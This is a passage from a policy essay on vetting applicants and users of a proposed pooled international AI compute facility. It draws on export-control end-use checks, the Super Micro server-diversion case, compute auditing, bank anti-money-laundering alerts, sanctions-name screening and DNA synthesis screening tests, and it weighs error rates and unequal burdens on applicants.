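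A company wouldn't automatically get the same level as its country. Under the proposal, the institution could refuse a firm from a full member state if the firm had worrying ties to a government outside the trusted group or appeared on a European sanctions list. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could still join particular programmes under strict security rules. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, also proposes screening private companies that want to help fund the institution.

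An existing member would act as the main contact for each candidate state, and the members would then vote on whether to admit it. The contact arrangement, borrowed from a digital trade agreement that includes Singapore, should make negotiations quicker. But the contact state may have its own reasons for wanting the candidate in, so someone else should assess the application. Members that misbehaved could lose their votes or their access to sensitive technology, and could be expelled for the worst offences, such as unauthorised technology transfer.

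Europe may soon have a working example. On 2 December 2026, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private laboratory for European AI research. Paperjam's *IA* reports that seven countries plan to pool their supercomputers in it from 2027, along with more than €800 million from private contributors, but that each state's exact commitment is undecided.

Political criteria suit a facility shared by allies, but they would probably wreck one meant to make a worldwide cap acceptable, because China and many other countries would be asked to give up hardware in return for second-class access. Access levels based on inspection records would be easier to justify. A state that had fully opened its data centres to inspectors could have a larger quota and take its finished models home, while one with unresolved questions from its inspections could train and run models only on the pooled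 machines. If the facility later suspended that state, central staff could review its university researchers individually instead of cutting them all off.

### What other governments know

Intelligence services can find out things that applicants won't disclose. They might know that a listed party paid for the retired engineer's shares in the 14-month-old firm, or that officers from a missile unit work at the Institute for Applied Materials. Ordinary trade information can help too. The IAEA receives about 150 reports a year of nuclear purchases that suppliers refused. Chip sellers and cloud companies could similarly tell a pooled facility which customers they had turned away.

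Information that one state supplies about another makes up a very small part of what the IAEA uses. Most of its evidence comes from inspections and from states' own reports, which include about 700,000 accounting entries a year. When a state does supply a tip about another, specialists assess whether it is credible and compare it with everything else they have. If it needs following up, they always raise it first with the state concerned, which usually settles the matter. Some tips have turned out to be accurate, and others were not credible.

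The agency shares the information only with staff who need it for their work and keeps it on a separate network. A team for each country evaluates the evidence, a committee reviews the team's report, and the Director General presents the conclusions to the Board. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

Even with these precautions, states can supply bad information. In 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents the United States had given it about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. A pooled facility would attract worse information, since an anonymous tip is an easy way to delay a foreign competitor. Staff should record which state supplied each tip and whether it proved correct, and give less weight to states that are often wrong.

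### Evidence the applicant can't see

A government that learned about the missile officers from an informant won't let the facility share the details with the institute. If the facility could act only on evidence it could disclose, states would withhold their best information, and the facility would have to admit applicants it had good reason to refuse.

But an applicant can't answer an accusation it hasn't heard. The European Union's highest court ruled twice in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a UN terrorism list. The court found in 2008 that he hadn't had a proper chance to defend himself, and in 2013 that the authorities hadn't backed up their reasons with evidence. In 2009 the UN created an independent ombudsperson to hear people on that list and recommend whether to remove them.

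Staff can often use a secret tip to choose a question that open evidence will answer. For example, they can ask the retired engineer where the money for the shares came from and request the bank records, as they might with any new investor, without revealing what an intelligence service suspects. If the records are convincing, the tip was probably wrong or out of date.

When open evidence doesn't settle a state's accusation against an applicant, the facility could hold the request for up to 60 days while an independent reviewer with security clearance examined the secret material. The reviewer would need the original reports to test the claim, since a one-page summary from the accusing state can't be checked. The applicant should at least learn the general subject of the accusation, such as "undisclosed military staff", and be able to reply. If the state refused to show the reviewer its evidence,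 the facility should disregard the accusation.

### What personal data can cross borders

Privacy law also restricts what a national authority can send. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, sending personal data to an international organisation counts as a transfer outside the EU, even if the organisation's office is in Brussels, so the sender needs a legal route. The simplest is a European Commission decision that the recipient protects data adequately. In 2025 the European Patent Organisation became the first international organisation to receive one. Without such a decision, public bodies can use a binding agreement that gives the people concerned enforceable rights. The exceptions for important public interests and explicit consent are a poor basis for sending thousands of files. Consent is especially doubtful when anyone who withholds it loses access to computing.

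China's Personal Information Protection Law sets its own conditions for sending data abroad, and forbids organisations to give foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies personal data stored in China without official approval. A vetting office may not be a court or a law-enforcement body, but a cautious university would probably ask its government before replying. The treaty should therefore explicitly authorise the transfers, and each member should change its law where necessary before sponsoring applicants.

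The facility can also ask for less information. To check the materials student's supervisor, staff need to know whether the defence laboratory pays the student or will receive the model, but they don't need a personnel file. The authority can answer yes or no and say which records it checked. Staff can then sample those records during a visit, without copying them abroad.

Asking a state about an applicant can reveal information about that applicant. If staff write to a ministry about an exiled researcher, the ministry learns where that person is applying and perhaps where they live. Staff should tell applicants which authority they plan to contact and let them propose another source, such as a former employer abroad or the university where they now work.

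## Checking users after they are admitted

The facts that justified an approval can change before it expires. Suppose reviewers approve the 14-month-old firm after its founder removes the listed party, shows where the new shareholder's money came from and produces a plan for training a new model that needs all 400,000 GPU-hours. Six weeks later, another company buys the firm. Two engineers leave, and one of those who stay lends a password to a friend. The reviewers' decision was right when they made it, but the firm has since changed and its approval still has more than four months to run.

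The firm also has an incentive to resell its computing time. Its allotment is worth $2 million, and under a cap a barred buyer might pay several times that. If the firm's own product sells badly, the computing time may be the most valuable thing it has. Users who finish early have a further reason to sell, because their leftover hours would otherwise expire.

Arms-export officials already worry about companies changing owners. In fiscal year 2019, the US State Department completed its first round of visits designed for foreign companies that riskier owners had acquired, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department was concerned that American weapons sold to these companies might not stay where they were supposed to.

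### How export officials check a buyer

The US Commerce Department makes two kinds of end-use check, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* defines. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether a foreign company is genuine before the department decides on a licence. In a post-shipment verification, the officer confirms that the company received the goods lawfully and is using them lawfully. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) sets out the steps:

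1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions, and proposes which ones to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the American embassy.
3. The officer goes to the goods' final destination, looks for them and collects evidence of how the company uses them.
4. Within five days the specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
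5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list and starts any further action.

There are three ratings. "Favourable" means the company is complying, and "unfavourable" means the officer found signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its stated address.

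The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision, and 1,786 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of all the checks. BIS lists eleven such posts, so if all were filled, each officer averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week. Miller Chevalier reports that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in 2026 and began hiring, so more officers are coming. The congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

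The annual figures omit the number of companies that failed, but the audit gives results for the 676 checks in 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors found that BIS checks fewer than 1% of exported items and can't measure how much the checks improve compliance. BIS responded that a failure rate of almost 20% showed the checks were working. The auditors answered that BIS still had no systematic, risk-based way to decide how many checks it needs.

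Neither percentage shows how common diversion is. Specialists pick shipments to check because they look suspicious, so their failure rate should be higher than that of exports in general. The 1% figure is misleading in the other direction, because most American exports, such as grain, are outside BIS's control or pose little risk.

### Choosing cases and acting on the results

BIS publishes a targeting strategy for its staff every year. When the auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia and Belarus checks, most did not know about the strategy or use it. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and they searched millions of shipping records largely by hand.

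The follow-up to the visits is more worrying for anyone planning a facility. Auditors reviewed 157 files and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the central system. Specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks never led to an investigative lead. Fifteen of the companies with unverified checks were never added to the watch list, and adding another took 706 days. A pooled facility could avoid much of this by having software apply the first restriction as soon as a reviewer records a bad result.

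The State Department runs a separate programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern, through the policy office of the directorate that licenses arms exports (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its officials can check a buyer before licensing, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. They choose cases partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the 2025 fiscal year they reviewed 173,514 watch-list matches and started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, so a match alone rarely leads to a check.

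Officials closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases that year and found 27% unfavourable. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the buyer existed.

The State Department's unfavourable rate for arms buyers is far higher than Commerce's 5.6% for companies in the Russia and Belarus group, but the two agencies define the rating differently. The State Department counts refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, whereas Commerce would usually call it unverified. Adding Commerce's unverified and unfavourable ratings together gives 19.5%, which is much closer to the State Department's rate. A facility should record unverified and unfavourable results separately, because a user who ignores three emails may just be on holiday.

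Rates based on only a few checks are also unreliable. Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16. If a facility ranked countries by figures like these, the order would be largely due to chance.

### When a government refuses the visit

American officers have no right to enter a foreign company's premises, so they depend on the cooperation of the company and often of its government. JD Supra explains that if a government blocks a check, BIS can put the company on its public Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for shipments to the company, and they need a signed statement from it for other shipments. According to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, since October 2022 BIS has started proceedings to move a company to the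 Entity List if its government still blocks the check after 60 days.

This puts pressure on governments, but it can ruin a company that would have welcomed the inspectors. A pooled facility can do better because its members sign a treaty, in which they could agree to admit vetting staff within, say, 14 days. If a government broke that promise, the facility could cut the government's own computing hours first and meet the user by video or in another country.

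### Standing approval in return for reports

The data-centre version of the Validated End User programme lets exporters ship to approved centres without a separate licence for each shipment. Approved centres keep inventory logs, report every six months and agree to let American officials visit.

The logs make the visits more useful because an inspector who counts the machines can't easily tell which ones are missing without a current list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's ordinary records show what exporters have shipped to a company over time, not what is in the building today, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

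A pooled facility could offer similar terms to a large university. Staff would approve the university's own checking system instead of vetting 60 projects a year from scratch, and would receive regular reports on who had access and for what. Six months between reports is too long, because the example firm could use its entire allotment in that time. Monthly reports would be reasonable, and central reviewers would still vet tier 3 projects.

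The facility should also say when it can withdraw a standing approval. In September 2025 BIS announced that it would remove three Chinese facilities from the wider Validated End User programme at the end of the year. It presented this as closing a loophole for foreign-owned chip plants, not as a punishment for breaking the rules. The facility should give several months' notice to a university that loses its status through a change of policy, but not to one that has been lending accounts to a barred laboratory.

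### The Super Micro indictment

Even an in-person visit can fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, then had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

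To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. They prepared some for a manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The indictment also alleges that a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

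These are allegations, and the case is ongoing. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea doesn't prove every detail of the indictment or the guilt of the other two men. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

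Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives and send their credentials before the visit, so that inspectors can check them at the door. Inspectors should also test whether the machines work and look for signs that somebody has moved the stickers. For stronger proof, they can switch on a chip and use the secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it to verify its identity, since the key can't be peeled off and moved like a sticker.

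The paper rates on-site inspection "High" for effectiveness, meaning it is hard to evade. I think that rating is fair if the inspector switches machines on, but too high if the inspector only reads their labels. Advance notice also makes evasion easier, because it gives the user time to fill a warehouse with replicas. Unannounced visits, which the paper also suggests, would leave less time for this.

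### What changes when the facility owns the machines

A pooled facility holds its own chips, so it doesn't need to check their location. It also has much better records than an exporter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance, including chip-hours, chip type, network connections and power draw. The paper rates this monitoring as usable now. Heim and Egan add that a provider can keep verifying a customer's identity after approval.

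After admission, the hard part is checking the person rather than the machine. The records may show that account 4,117 ran 64 chips overnight, but not who typed the commands. An approved researcher who lets somebody else do the work poses the same kind of problem as a replica server.

Most people who lend an account probably do it to save time. For example, a supervisor might share a password with a new student because the facility takes two weeks to approve an extra user. The best remedy is to approve added colleagues within a day or two when the project hasn't changed. People who still share passwords are then more worth investigating, because they have an easy, permitted alternative.

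Staff can look for accounts that are active in two distant cities at once, a new device followed by a burst of large jobs, or results going to an unfamiliar organisation. All of these have innocent explanations. Researchers travel, privacy software can make a user in Nairobi appear to be in Frankfurt, and many people run scripts that submit jobs overnight. The facility should give such scripts their own credentials, tied to a named person, so they don't set off the same alarms.

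Short-notice video calls would help staff check that the person they admitted is still the one using the account. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors who inspect a data centre by video should give unpredictable instructions, which makes it harder to show them a recording. Vetting staff could similarly call a user, compare the face with the identity record, and ask the person to log in with their own security key and explain why a recent job stopped. If the facility had 2,000 users and called 5% of them each month for 15 minutes, the calls would take 25 hours of staff time a month. A willing stand-in could still prepare for a call, but would have to stay available and follow the work for months.

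### Auditing the computing time

A compute provisioning audit measures how much computation a customer has received. Avellar and Grunewald designed it for commercial cloud providers, which would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The provider gathers the logs and bills for each customer, then calculates:

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

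The example firm's full allotment is 91 H100s for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, this gives:

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 15.8 × 10^6 × 91 ≈ 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The provider then adds up the GPU-hours used by all the customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. Here, 91 chips running for 4,380 hours come to about 399,000 GPU-hours, which matches the allotment. If the logged jobs came to only 250,000 GPU-hours but the provider had billed for 400,000, someone would have to find the missing jobs.

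Utilisation is the least reliable number in the formula. Where a provider can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would allow a default figure or an estimate from power use. But at 70% utilisation, the same 400,000 hours would produce 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, though few large jobs run that efficiently. Number format is a more practical concern, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the firm trained in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in the same number of hours. Auditors should therefore measure utilisation where they can and record the format, and the treaty should say how to count 8-bit operations.

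A firm's total hours would be the same if it had resold half of them. To look for resale, staff need to break the total down by account and compare it with the firm's plan. Suppose one engineer's account used 70% of the hours, including some during three weeks when the engineer was on leave. The total would look normal, but staff would have reason to call about that account.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits "Medium". Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection for detecting customers who split their work among providers. It could let two providers discover that the same customer was close to a threshold at both, without sharing their full customer lists.

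The facility's staff need auditing too. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, and users' jobs, maintenance and idle time should add up to that figure. If they don't, an employee may have given time to somebody who never applied. The example firm's whole allotment is less than 0.5% of the total, so an outside auditor would need accurate records of idle time to notice if that much were missing.

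### When to vet a user again

A fixed date is a poor guide to when a user needs another check. At 91 chips, the example firm would take 46 days to use 100,000 hours, but with 400 chips it would take ten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A facility could apply the same idea to each allotment and combine it with dates, as in this illustrative schedule:

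| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for listed parties | Daily, by software | Daily, including the ultimate parent | Daily, including every known owner |
| Account holders' identity | Every 12 months | Every six months | Every three months, plus short-notice calls |
| Ownership | Only after a warning sign | Every 12 months | Every six months and before any new allotment |
| Use compared with the plan | Automatic alerts | At half the allotment | At each quarter of the allotment |
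| Full re-check at random | 1 user in 100 each year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |

The random re-checks can catch problems that staff did not expect and that the other checks may miss. They also keep users from predicting when the next check will come.

Some events should bring the next review forward:

| Event | How staff find out | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buys 5% of a tier 3 firm, or gains control of any firm | The firm must report it within seven days; staff also watch company registers | Redraw the ownership chart |
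| An account holder changes jobs | The university closes the login, or the firm confirms its user list each month | Close the account |
| An owner, user or payer joins a sanctions or export-control list | Daily search | Hold downloads and confirm the match |
| A different company starts paying | Payment records | Ask for the contract |
| A user approved only to run a model starts training one | Usage records | Ask for a revised plan |
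| The sponsor loses its standing | The facility's own decision | Re-check the sponsor's work on this user |

Usage records won't always show that a user's purpose has changed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their jobs. An alert is therefore a reason to ask the user about the job, but a lack of alerts is only weak evidence that the user's purpose hasn't changed.

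### From a question to a suspension

After most of these events, staff should first ask the user about what happened. The user might have five working days to answer while their jobs keep running. For the firm that changed hands, staff would ask for the sale agreement and the new owner's details, as they would have before approval.

If the user doesn't answer or the answer is unconvincing, staff can pause downloads, so that the user can keep working but can't take the trained model out of the facility. This is probably the most useful step between questioning a user and suspending them, because a model can't be recalled once it has left. The pause has to cover every way out, including copying the model into another user's folder. It does little good if a hidden client only wants answers from the model and can read them on the screen.

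The next step is to pause the jobs. Training software usually saves its progress at intervals, so a pause should lose only the work done since the last save. If the example firm saves every hour, it would lose at most 91 GPU-hours, worth about $455. If the facility finds that the firm did nothing wrong, it should return that time and extend the end date.

A full suspension closes every account on the project. It is the right first response when staff confirm that a listed party controls the user, or find an unapproved person doing barred work. In less clear cases, two reviewers should agree to the suspension and give written reasons. One reviewer could order a hold or a pause, which should end after 14 days unless a second reviewer renews it. Without this limit, a user could lose months of computing time because somebody forgot to close a file.

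## Measuring errors, costs and unequal burdens

The facility's staff can count the applicants they refuse and the users they suspend. To judge whether the vetting works, they also have to estimate how many front companies they never noticed and how many of the refused applicants were honest, which they may never learn.

### Two thousand applications

Suppose 2,000 applicants apply each year and 1% of them, or 20, are fronts. A first screen catches 16 of the fronts (80%) and misses 4, and it wrongly flags 99 of the legitimate applicants (5%). Only 14% of the flagged applicants are fronts, because legitimate applicants outnumber fronts by 99 to one.

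Reviewers then recheck the 115 flagged files. If they uphold 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, the facility refuses about 14 fronts and 10 legitimate applicants, and admits about 6 other fronts. This assumes that the reviewers have better evidence than the first screen used. If they reread the same documents, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

The 1% is a guess, since nobody knows how many fronts would apply. The table keeps the same error rates and changes only that figure.

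| Share of applicants that are fronts | Fronts refused | Legitimate applicants refused | Fronts admitted | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 10 | 0.6 | 87% |
| 1% | 14 | 10 | 6 | 41% |
| 5% | 72 | 10 | 28 | 12% |
| 10% | 144 | 9 | 56 | 6% |

If 0.1% of applicants are fronts, nearly everyone the facility turns away is innocent, but if 10% are, the same staff doing the same checks let in about one front a week.

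Staff can't tell which row is right from the number of flags alone. If 1% of applicants are fronts, the screen produces 115 flags, but it would also produce 115 if there were no fronts and the false-alarm rate were 5.75% instead of 5%. Staff would have to know their error rates very precisely to estimate the number of fronts from the flags.

The prevalence of fronts also changes the cost of catching each one. If a second review takes ten hours at $80 an hour, 115 reviews cost $92,000, or about $6,400 for each front refused. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the cost is about $56,000 for each front, most of it spent on clearing honest applicants.

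A stricter first screen might catch 95% of the fronts but wrongly flag 20% of the legitimate applicants. In the 1% case, about 3 fronts would then get in instead of 6, but reviewers would have to read 415 files and would refuse about 40 legitimate applicants instead of 10. That is roughly 11 more legitimate applicants refused for each extra front stopped. This tradeoff could be reasonable for requests of 400,000 GPU-hours but is a bad one for a student who wants 500, so the strictness of the screen should vary by tier.

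### What banks have learned from their alerts

Banks have far more experience with false alarms than anyone in computing, though they publish little about it. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their activity in 2017. Their staff reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or 4% of the alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of one alert in 600 leading to follow-up.

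That figure probably makes the alerts look worse than they are, because police don't tell a bank every time they use a report. It also reflects how much banks report, since they may be fined heavily for missing a launderer but aren't fined for sending a useless report. Reviewers at a compute facility would likewise flag many legitimate applicants if they were blamed only for admitting fronts.

LexisNexis put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. The company sells compliance tools, so it has an interest in the estimate.

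It is hard to establish whether anti-money-laundering checks reduce crime, partly because no country has stopped them to measure the effect. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. In a 2020 article, the researcher Ronald Pol calculated that anti-money-laundering policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance cost over a hundred times what authorities recovered. Defenders point out that banks' reports also help investigators. The criminal branch of the US tax service says that about 87% of the cases it recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024 involved someone named in a bank filing. But banks file so many reports that a match doesn't prove the report helped, and confiscation figures don't count the criminals whom the checks deterred.

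A pooled facility could do better than a bank on this point because it controls the compute that a barred user wants, whereas a launderer refused by one bank can try another. Even so, the facility could not infer from the number of refusals that its vetting was preventing harm.

### Names that don't match

Searching for listed parties also produces false alarms, since many people share a name with someone on a list. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured how well software tells such names apart. They took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from the US Treasury's sanctions lists, and paired each with an identical string, a harmless variant, a similar but different string and an unrelated one. They then used conventional name-matching software and language models to score each pair.

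Conventional software compares the letters in names, so it gives similar scores to "Havin Bank Ltd", which is the listed Havin Bank Limited, and "Haven Banking Co.", which is a different company. Raising the score needed for a match reduced false alarms but made the software miss many true matches. The larger language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true matches.

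A facility would see different rates, because half of the test pairs were true matches, while almost none of the names on real applications would be. More importantly, Allen and Hatfield left out individuals' names and used only ten countries, all of which use the Latin alphabet. They note that the languages most represented on the American lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, for which conversion between alphabets makes matching less reliable.

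Converting names to the Latin alphabet can cause both missed matches and false ones. The software may miss a listed person who spells their Arabic name differently from the list. Dozens of Chinese names with different characters can all become "Li Wei" when written without tone marks, and so match the same entry. The test is therefore a good reason to try language models, but it provides very little evidence of how they would treat the applicants most likely to be falsely matched. Staff should test the models on names in the original script, with dates of birth.

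OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that false alarms become a minor burden if no human has to read them. Applicants would benefit too, because a match that software clears in seconds causes no delay. But software could also clear a real match without anyone noticing, so reviewers should read a random sample of the cleared matches.

Speed wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The larger models took just under half a second per comparison, which is too slow for card payments. But if the facility received 2,000 applications a year containing 10,000 names, and simple software narrowed each name to 20 possible matches, a model could make all the comparisons in about 25 hours.

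### Sending in false applications

Random re-checks tend to miss fronts when they are rare among cleared applicants, just as they tend to miss a sponsor that cheats only occasionally. In the 1% example, the first screen clears 1,885 applicants, four of whom are fronts. A random sample of 100 cleared applicants has only a one-in-five chance of including at least one front.

Test applications can measure wrongful approvals because the tester already knows the right answer. An outside team invents front organizations, submits applications from them and counts how many the staff approve. Reviewers know that tests happen but not which files are tests, and the team withdraws each application before anyone receives computing time. Member states would have to lend genuine identity documents, because tests with forged ones would mostly measure the team's skill at forgery.

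Fifty tests a year would give a useful but rough estimate of the detection rate. If staff caught 40 of them, the true rate could plausibly lie between 67% and 89%. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of front that the testers had thought of, and a foreign intelligence service might devise others that are harder to detect.

The same method can measure unfairness. Volunteers could submit pairs of honest applications that differ only in the applicant's country, much as *Global Shell Games* varied its invented customers. If staff asked a Kenyan applicant for three more documents than the Canadian applicant in the same pair, the facility would know that the difference came from the country, not the project.

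### The influenza orders

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar vetting problem. Most customers are ordinary biologists, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so responsible suppliers check both the order and the customer. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 suppliers by sending them disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They first reported the result in May 2024. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the FBI had approved the test.

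The person placing the orders used a false name, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit with no laboratory. American guidance advised suppliers that spotted a worrying sequence to ask the institution's biosafety officer whether the customer had a legitimate need for it. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped. Only one of them asked for third-party authorisation, because of a toxin sequence in the same set of orders, and it sent the influenza fragments without comment.

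The test could not distinguish suppliers that failed to recognise the fragments from suppliers that recognised them but shipped them without asking for authorisation. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening group, later told the researchers that they had spotted the sequences but shipped them because each fragment was legal to sell and harmless by itself. Some said that asking for authorisation would lose them customers.

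The consortium called the test misleading. It replied that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both orders and customers correctly (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). This objection is fair if a supplier had confirmed the connection, because an odd order from a trusted laboratory is much less alarming than one from a stranger. But an impostor can also mention a famous university, so recognising the name doesn't confirm the connection. Testers at a pooled facility should avoid this dispute by deciding in advance whether a case tests an unknown applicant or one relying on a known institution's reputation.

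In a follow-up several weeks later, the researchers sent undisguised orders to eight American companies outside the consortium. The researchers expected law enforcement to have spoken to the suppliers by then. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity or reported the order.

Companies' actual checks can differ a good deal from the checks they describe. Epstein and colleagues describe interviews in which suppliers said they treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until screening showed otherwise. A facility that surveyed its own reviewers might get equally reassuring answers.

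American rules on customer checks changed repeatedly after the test. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders and verified the customers behind worrying orders. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025, within weeks of its start date, and its replacement came out 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy relies less on suppliers' own declarations. NIST will write the standards and send its own test orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that suppliers must run know-your-customer checks, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

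The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only buyers with federal research money. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the funds to do it. British guidance from October 2024 recommends verifying the identity behind every order and asking customers to update their details every 18 months. A proposed EU law would make screening compulsory. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

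Under a cap on computing, the facility doesn't face the commercial pressure that a DNA supplier does, because an applicant it offends can't take the business to a less careful competitor. The facility's reviewers are therefore more likely than a DNA supplier's to refuse too many people.

### Who gets flagged

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applicants come from countries whose company registers are incomplete or offline, and staff wrongly flag 15% of them, or 60 people. If staff also wrongly flag 2.5% of the other 1,600, or 40 people, the overall rate is still about 5%.

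The second review can widen the gap, because reviewers clear people by finding better documents, which applicants in the first group lack. If reviewers uphold 30% of the false flags in the first group and 10% in the second, they refuse 18 of the 400 honest applicants in the first group and 4 of the 1,600 in the second. An honest applicant from the first group is then 18 times as likely to be refused as one from the second.

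A bank may drop a whole group of customers when checking them costs more than they bring in. Regulators call this de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts, including the largest one serving Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad. A 2020 study from the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

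A 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramäki for the Center for Global Development found that countries that FATF listed as high-risk received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Charities also suffer because of where they work. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

The rules are not the only cause. The US Treasury's 2023 review concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions about which customers to serve, and small customers in risky countries were never very profitable. A public facility doesn't need a profit, but its reviewers have limited hours, and one file from a country with no working register can take as long as five from Denmark. Staff can exclude these applicants without announcing a ban, by leaving the difficult files until last.

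Small firms pay more for each hour of compute they receive, because paperwork costs much the same whatever the size of the request. If certified ownership documents and translations cost $1,500, they add 30% to the cost of a $5,000 request and 0.3% to that of a $500,000 request. Large firms also have lawyers who handle this kind of paperwork regularly.

Vetting is hardest on stateless and displaced researchers. A stateless person may have no passport from any country, and someone who fled a war may have left their degree certificate behind. Their former university may have closed, or its officials may be the people they fled from. An interview can also wrongly count against them. The gene-synthesis consortium's protocol recommends checking that customers come across as knowledgeable and consistent, but it is harder to come across that way in a third language or after learning to be vague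 with officials.

### Remedies and what they cost

Helping applicants with documents is the cheapest remedy, though it does little for people whose documents no longer exist. The facility could pay for translations, keep a list of the documents each country can actually supply, and let the applicant's named contact help with the form. The contact shouldn't also decide the case, because they might approve answers they had suggested.

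References can fill some of that gap. Since 2010, American guidance on DNA orders has allowed suppliers to use references for customers who have no institution or publications. If a displaced chemist's former co-authors are now in three countries, their references are decent evidence of who the chemist is, especially if staff choose whom to call from the published papers.

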